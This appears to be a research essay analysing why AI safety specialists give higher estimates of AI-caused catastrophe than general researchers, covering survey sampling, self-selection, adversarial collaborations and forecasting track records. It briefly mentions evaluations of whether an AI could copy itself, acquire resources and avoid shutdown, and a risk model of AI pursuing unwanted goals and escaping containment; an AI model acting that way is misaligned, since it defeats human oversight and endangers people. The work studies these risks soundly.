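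Some evidence from other surveys suggests that a group's outlook affects how readily its members respond. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, including highly cited AI researchers and participants in a philosophy conference who were often critical of bold claims about AI. Müller and Bostrom thought the response rates reflected the differences between the groups. But Müller had organised the philosophy conference, so its participants may have replied because they knew him.

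*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) provides no evidence that interest in the subject makes people more willing to answer, because its reported completion rates conflict with its own counts. In 2018 its survey team approached randomly selected attendees at three AI conferences, one on human-level AI and two general. The paper gives completion rates of 50.6% for the human-level AI conference and 37.5% for the general ones. By its counts, however, 45 of 120 people completed the survey at the human-level AI conference (37.5%), and 119 of 286 did at the general ones (42%). The survey does show that asking people in person can produce a much higher response rate than email.

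### Small samples of specialists

Surveys of safety specialists often have higher response rates than ESPAI. The rate was 38% for Bensinger's 2021 survey and 56% for the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. But these are percentages of the people on lists that the surveyors drew up. Nobody knows how many safety specialists there are, so nobody can say what fraction of the field the lists covered or check whether the people on them resembled the rest. ESPAI, by contrast, invited nearly everyone in a clearly defined group, but most of them did not answer.

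Surveyors also have trouble controlling who takes part. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, received 53 responses, fewer than its organisers had hoped for. They invited similar numbers of people from each research area, but far fewer people answered from some areas than from others. Some respondents may have received the survey from colleagues. Because responses were anonymous, the organisers couldn't check whether people had favoured their own specialities. They are considering paying respondents next time, as AI Impacts does.

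Chance alone cannot explain the difference between the 59 safety leaders of 2026 and the conference authors. If the leaders had been a random sample from a large field, the field's true median would very probably lie between their 22nd and 38th lowest answers. Those answers are well within the middle half of the leaders' responses, which runs from 14% to 50%, and so are far above the conference authors' 5%. But the leaders were not a random sample. They came from a guest list, which had the problems that critics of the summit raised, and some attendees withheld their answers.

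If surveyors mostly reach the more worried specialists, the specialists' figures are also too high, which would offset some or all of any exaggeration in ESPAI. The correction could be large. If the summit's organisers had missed one specialist for every two they reached, and all the missing ones put the risk below 14%, the combined median would be about 14% instead of 25%, because about a quarter of the leaders also gave 14% or less.

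## Evidence on whether study changes minds or worried people enter the field

If worried researchers are more likely than others to enter safety work, that alone could produce a large gap between the two groups. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who enter safety work | Enter | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 1% | 7 | 693 |
| 10% | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
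| 40% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

The 37 people who enter safety have a median estimate of 40%, compared with 2% for the 963 who stay. The means are closer, at about 25% and 7%. Most of the highly worried researchers never go into safety, so a survey of those who stay would still include many of them.

Weaker sorting could also produce the observed gap. If the shares entering the field were 1%, 2% and 5%, the 16 entrants would have a median of 10%, five times the median of everyone else. That is the same ratio as between the 2026 safety leaders and the 2023 conference authors.

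A single survey can't show whether worried people enter the field or studying safety makes people worried. If a lottery had picked the 37 people and safety research had then convinced most of them that the risk was 40%, the survey results could look the same.

### Two mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman was worried about AI before he made safety his work. According to Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared AI could kill everyone. He had already written a paper with Andrew Critch that classifies the ways this might happen. In September he announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

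The paper also shows that he had studied the subject before he changed jobs. His worry therefore came before the career, as the self-selection explanation predicts, but his case doesn't show whether it came before the studying. He also moved because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. If many people enter safety for reasons unrelated to danger, sorting by level of worry will be weaker than in the invented example.

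High stakes could weaken it too. Gowers points out that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Someone who puts the risk at only 2% could find that reason enough to switch to AI safety.

Gowers, himself a prominent mathematician, was less concerned than Tsimerman when he agreed to join the new institute's scientific advisory panel, and only then decided to think harder about the risk. He had been resisting the subject, partly because he feared it would confront him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Some researchers who know little about the arguments may likewise have avoided them because they suspected what the conclusion would be, and a survey would not distinguish them from researchers who were simply unfamiliar with the subject.

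He also describes what expertise might consist of. In his account, arguments about AI risk come in layers: the objections that occur to people immediately, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. He writes that until recently his own objections came from the first layer, such as that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. If most conference authors are in the position he was in, learning the standard replies ought to raise their estimates.

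### Conference authors who have thought about it more

ESPAI provides a rough test of this. Respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, which AI Impacts points out was also the median for the whole sample. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%.

The difference does not appear on ESPAI's other risk question. When respondents divided their probability among five long-run outcomes, the median for extremely bad ones was 5% both among those who had thought more and among those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues also published a table in which 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% is inconsistent with the 5% median, which requires at least half of the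 group to have answered 5% or less. It would be unwise to quote the 71% without rechecking the public data.

The medians are a problem for a simple version of the expertise explanation. Going from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the estimated odds of catastrophe, but going from 5% to the safety leaders' 25% multiplies them by more than six. Some of the difference between 5% and 9% is presumably there because worried people think about the subject more. So if thinking about AI's social impacts raises people's estimates, the amount that conference authors typically do seems to explain only a modest part of the gap.

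Serious study could still have a larger effect, since Field found that most respondents barely knew some basic concepts of safety research. The sample may also be skewed, because some conference authors who study the arguments and find them convincing may leave for safety jobs and stop publishing at the venues ESPAI covers. Those who have thought a lot and stayed would then be disproportionately people who had found the arguments weak, which would make study look less persuasive than it is.

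### Two months of organised disagreement

Studies in which people hear opposing arguments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can record opinions before and after. One such study was the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of domain experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and discussions. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

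Neither side persuaded the other much. The AI experts' median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Experts and superforecasters also still disagreed about dangers other than AI. After the discussion, the domain experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 4%.

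Some readers thought the participants had too little time to consider AI. The tournament had 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, so someone who spent 60 hours had about an hour per question. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. One participant who expected rapid progress admitted being unprepared to explain why.

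The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT. The other 11 were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that leaves a tiny population or economy for at least a million years.

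The sceptics began with a reading list recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both were asked to summarise the other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

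| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

At the end of the debate, the concerned group's median forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was changing quickly in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which counted as a catastrophe only if humanity also died out or collapsed. Only one gave a reason that sounds like learning from an argument, namely a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct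 after humans arose.

The sceptics are the better test of the expertise explanation, because they did most of the reading and should have raised their forecasts if that explanation is right. Five did, but four lowered theirs. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so it is hard to argue that the sceptics had never properly encountered the case for worry.

The result may understate how much study can change the average conference author's views. Anyone whom the XPT had persuaded to raise their estimate above 1% would not have qualified as a sceptic, so the study began with people whom months of argument had already failed to persuade. Most of them were also professional-standard forecasters, not machine learning researchers, and may have had a settled way of treating dramatic predictions that a computer vision researcher lacks.

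Rosenberg and colleagues describe a difference of this kind. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they tended to doubt arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. These are assumptions about how to reason, which neither side could easily refute with facts about AI.

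Beliefs also often shift little when scholars collaborate with their critics on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The failure to converge on AI risk therefore doesn't show that either side was unusually stubborn.

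### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, most of which would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

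That sounds like very little, but simple arithmetic limits how much any question can do. Let $a$ be the concerned person's current estimate and $b$ the sceptic's, and suppose both think a dangerous finding has probability $q$. Write $a_1$ and $b_1$ for their estimates if it happens, and $a_0$ and $b_0$ if it doesn't. Each person's current estimate has to be the average of their two possible future ones, so

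$$q(a_1-b_1)+(1-q)(a_0-b_0)=a-b$$

If the concerned person would remain the more worried of the two either way, the expected gap after the finding equals today's gap. The two can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the finding is, or if some result would make the other person the more worried one. So a small expected reduction in the gap doesn't rule out large changes of mind.

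Many participants did expect evidence to change their own minds. For at least half of each group, one of the questions was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and who would drop to 6.2% after one result and rise to 29.7% otherwise. The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views, whereas theoretical arguments had not. If general researchers are similar, more experiments will narrow the gap in views more than further reading will.

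The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. They disagreed most about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

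This comparison changes both the deadline and the list of disasters, so it can't show how much each mattered. But the medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, so a broader definition of disaster can't explain the gap by itself.

*Why They Disagree (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion from public debate. It compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and finds that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, not values. Evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, but a sceptic who expects the decisive events in 2450 won't learn much by 2030.

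### What an hour's talk did

Ordinary audiences can be easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares polled people immediately before and after their discussion at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the last 13 were given to the audience.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
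|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Across all 89 people, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The pattern looks like learning, since people who had already heard the arguments had less to learn from them. The figure for experts comes from only two people, so their apparent decline means very little.

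However, if exposure to the arguments had a lasting effect, people who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, and they didn't. The effect of a talk may fade, or newcomers who attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be unusually worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and did not poll people again later. They also acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers just after hearing an author argue for them.

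The talk and the adversarial collaboration support different conclusions, and neither included conference authors. Field's reading experiment did, but it was small and could have detected only a large effect. The evidence that a good argument can shift a newcomer's view slightly is stronger than the evidence that argument can move a well-informed sceptic to anything near 25%.

### Knowledge, community and careers

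People who agree that specialists are more worried than other researchers disagree about what this implies about the risk. Some think specialists are more worried because they know arguments that others haven't heard. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration heard the arguments and were not convinced, which is evidence against a strong version of this view. An experimenter could test the view by randomly assigning conference authors to several weeks of study, including the best objections, and questioning them again six months later. If their estimates of the risk rose and stayed higher, that would suggest that knowledge increases worry, though people can also be persuaded by bad arguments.

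Others think specialists belong to a community that reinforces its members' beliefs. The adversarial collaboration offers weak evidence for this. For each side, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants trusted their peers to respond to good evidence than because they wanted to fit in, but the study could not separate the two explanations. Social pressure could also affect general researchers, since some academics fear mockery for taking extreme scenarios seriously.

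Safety fellowships could provide a better test. Applicants who just miss a place are probably about as worried as those who just get one. If the organisers gave both groups the same reading, and only those who spent months among specialists became more worried, the community would be the likely cause.

A third view is that general researchers' careers reward them for discounting the risk. Believing that their own work could help to kill everyone is uncomfortable, and resigning over it is expensive. But the same argument works against specialists, whose jobs and status depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Because the argument applies to both groups, it needs separate evidence, and ESPAI provides little. Industry researchers and academics both gave a median of 5%, although industry researchers would seem to have more to lose from a slowdown.

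Better evidence would come from people whose incentives change while their knowledge stays about the same, such as researchers who have just left an AI company. If their estimates of AI risk jumped within weeks of leaving, new arguments would be an unlikely explanation. But they might have left because their views were already changing, so someone would need to have asked for their estimates well before they resigned.

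### Following people into the field

A study that questioned the same people before they entered safety work and again some years later would settle most of this. If $S_0$ and $R_0$ are the average estimates of future specialists and other researchers at the start, and $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_R$ are the average changes in each group since then, the later gap is

$$(S_0-R_0)+(\Delta_S-\Delta_R)$$

The first part is sorting, and the second is any change in people's views after they entered the field, whether from learning or social influence. In the invented example, the second part is zero.

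The main difficulty is that a follow-up survey would include few people who had moved into safety. If AI Impacts resurveyed its 2,778 respondents from 2023, and 3.7% of them had moved into safety, as in the example, that would be about 100 people. When Zhang and colleagues recontacted ESPAI's 2016 respondents, they obtained usable matched forecasts from about one in seven. At that rate, the new survey would have matched forecasts from only 14 or 15 specialists. LEAP already surveys the same experts repeatedly, but it has 339 of them, so probably only a few would move into safety each year.

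It is easier to ask specialists what they used to think. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found a shift away from the single-AI scenario in 2020, which suggests that working on safety changes people's views, and not always towards the most dramatic scenario. But their question was not about total risk, and people often misremember what they used to believe. Safety fellowships could avoid relying on memory by asking every applicant for a risk estimate before choosing whom to admit, and asking all of them again a few years later.

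## How the groups' forecasts have fared

The expertise explanation also predicts that specialists forecast AI progress better than their colleagues. Researchers can already test this, whereas tracking people as they move into safety work would take years. There is still little evidence, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

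### What a track record can test

Resolved forecasts mostly test whether people judged the speed of AI progress correctly. Researchers will be able to check by 2030 whether AI has won a mathematics medal, but they can't score an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 early enough for the result to be useful.

Waiting a decade would hardly help. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and another puts it at 5%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026. If nothing has gone wrong by 2036, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only

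$$\frac{0.95^{10/74}}{0.75^{10/74}} \approx 1.03$$

Someone who began by trusting the two equally would then trust the second one 51% to 49%.

### Conference authors on mathematics

ESPAI's 2023 respondents forecast when AI could do 39 narrower tasks, and the biggest surprise has come from the mathematical ones. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by about 2050. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day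 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that further computer checks confirmed it.

On a strict reading, this doesn't meet the milestone, because the full wording in Grace and colleagues' appendix requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But ESPAI asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. A lab that can prove the Riemann hypothesis with some guidance can probably solve an easier problem on the list without any. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model had already disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős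 made in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The 2050 date therefore looks more than twenty years too late.

A milestone can arrive well before its 50% date without making the forecast unreasonable, because a 50% date implies an even chance of arrival by then. ESPAI respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. HLMI would have to be at least as good at mathematics as human mathematicians, so the group did not treat very rapid progress in mathematics as impossible.

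The order in which respondents expected things to happen is harder to excuse. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in about 2040, before it could do either of the mathematical research tasks. No company seems to have demonstrated a robot that can do the wiring, but AI has already found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The other research task was to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems good enough for top journals, with a forecast 50% chance of this happening by about 2045. The Riemann hypothesis and Erdős's conjecture don't settle whether AI can do this, since people posed both.

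Respondents also expected some easier tasks to take AI slightly longer than they did. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune an open-source language model from a one-sentence instruction. By the end of 2025, AI had overtaken the human experts' reference score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small model.

### Forecasts that came too early

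Conference authors have also expected some things too soon. In February 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published an informal check of the 32 narrow tasks in ESPAI's 2016 round. The median respondent had given a 50% chance that AI could beat the best players at new levels of the game Angry Birds within four years, play StarCraft at the top level from video of the screen within five, and fold laundry as well as a shop worker within five and a half. According to the check, none of these had happened after more than six years. Progress had been faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

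Grace and colleagues asked about 18 of the 2016 tasks again in later rounds of their survey, and respondents gave later expected dates for 15 of them than in 2016.

Overall, the respondents' medians implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible by the time of the check, and Rethink Priorities judged that ten were. It also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

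$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The conference authors scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Rethink Priorities concluded that the conference authors had done fairly well.

That may be generous, because someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. The respondents were right about the overall pace, but distinguishing between tasks barely improved their score, partly because the method rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. The outcomes were also debatable, and the check's author reversed two of them after a reader objected.

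The same reader thought the 2022 forecasts were much worse. Respondents had estimated that AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI could already do. The reader concluded that the 2016 group had been lucky. Another possibility is that asking how many years a task will take suggests that nobody has done it yet, so people who don't follow that area guess a few years.

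### LEAP's experts on coding and mathematics

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, but progress has already overtaken some of them. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panellists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

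The result comes from only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though together they had solved three different problems. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and a model with a true success rate of about 15% could occasionally solve five by luck. The experts were probably too cautious, but the set is too small to tell by how much.

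In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth expected by December had happened within three weeks.

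The Riemann proof also appears to settle LEAP's 2025 question about the Millennium Prize Problems, fourteen years before its deadline. That question allowed AI either to solve a problem or to help substantially, so Alpöge's guidance doesn't disqualify the proof. If the Forecasting Research Institute agrees, the quarter of experts who gave the highest probabilities, at least 81%, will have a squared error of 0.04 or less, while the quarter who gave the lowest, 30% or below, will have one of at least 0.49.

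One question isn't enough to rank anyone, and the published results don't show how LEAP's safety specialists answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and examine their views on other topics.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

The closest thing to a group of safety specialists whose forecasts have been scored is the 421 people who predicted what would happen in 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results and describes this combination as fairly common in the AI safety community. But AI Digest recruited most respondents through social media and its newsletter, and 27% said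 they had no professional or academic experience in AI.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human reference score is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
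| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast benchmark scores well. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, so people with very short timelines did not generally exaggerate progress. However, about two-thirds of the respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 72%.

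Respondents did worse at forecasting AI's effects on the world. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected public concern to increase roughly fivefold, but it rose by about half.

Their record on dangerous capabilities was mixed. They thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, and it raised both. But although most of them took the risk of extinction seriously, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which it also did. Many had doubted that AI could give useful help to people with only basic training.

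Three staff of the AI Futures Project, known for short timelines, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. This is impressive, although the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists only staff who had agreed to put their names to their forecasts. On the questions where these three did worst, they had expected faster progress than occurred.

The same post suggests that, since the group was about right on benchmarks and its median date for HLMI was 2030, AI is "naively" on track for HLMI in 2030. The qualifier is needed because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year's events about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the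 company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. The two differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

Only one study has directly compared people's accuracy with their estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, that had known answers. On AI, participants had given these probabilities to what then happened:

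| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by the product of the four ratios:

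$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

These results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four.

The experts lost this advantage on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have expected technology in general to advance quickly, which would also explain their larger error on carbon capture.

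The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so there was no sign that good short-range forecasters lean towards either side of the argument about extinction. The analysis could have missed a modest relationship, because scores based on 38 questions are noisy and, with at most 169 participants, only a correlation above roughly 0.15 could be distinguished from chance. Most of the questions were also not about AI.

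### From speed to catastrophe

The people who expected rapid progress in AI have mostly been closer to the truth since 2022. It is tempting to conclude that they are also more likely to be right about catastrophe. A simplified estimate of the risk shows what that inference leaves out:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = c \times m \times f$$

Here $c$ is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity by some date, $m$ is the chance that such AI pursues goals people don't want, and $f$ is the chance that developers and governments then fail to contain it. The groups' records in forecasting benchmark results are mainly evidence about $c$.

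Suppose a sceptic puts the three at 40%, 20% and 25%, which gives a 2% risk, and a specialist puts them at 80%, 60% and 50%, which gives 24%. If the sceptic concedes the point about speed and adopts the specialist's 80%, the sceptic's estimate rises only to 4%. The specialist's estimate is still six times as high because they disagree about the other two, which no coding benchmark measures.

Speed probably affects the other two factors as well, which would strengthen the inference. Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment or pass laws. LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so by their own reckoning, those who underestimated the pace should raise their risk estimates. Conference authors didn't obviously do this in 2023, when their timelines shortened but their median risk estimate stayed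 the same.

Forecasting skill might also carry over from one subject to another. Rethink Priorities mentions some evidence that it does, but found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

Nobody has a comparable record on the difficulty of alignment, but a few ESPAI questions cover closely related topics and will eventually have answers. For example, only 20% of the 912 conference authors asked in 2023 thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. If users can't do so in 2028, that would count against the idea that general researchers are complacent about understanding AI.

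The worried forecasters have a short and poor record of predicting how society responds to AI. AI Digest's respondents expected much more public concern than there was. Some concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had lowered their risk estimates because governments and the public seemed to be reacting to AI. If such people tend to overestimate the reaction, their own reasoning implies that the risk is higher than they thought. A sceptic could reply that people who misjudge how society responds to AI shouldn't be trusted to forecast catastrophe either.

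No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of safety specialists and general machine learning researchers on the same forecasting questions. The existing surveys can't substitute for such a study, because ESPAI's respondents answered in October 2023 and AI Digest's answered more than a year later, when they had seen much better models. The simplest way to compare the groups would be to send AI Digest's yearly questions to a random sample of conference authors and to the staff of safety organisations in the same week. The test should include questions about regulation and about how often AI systems disobey instructions, since benchmark questions alone would again measure only $c$.
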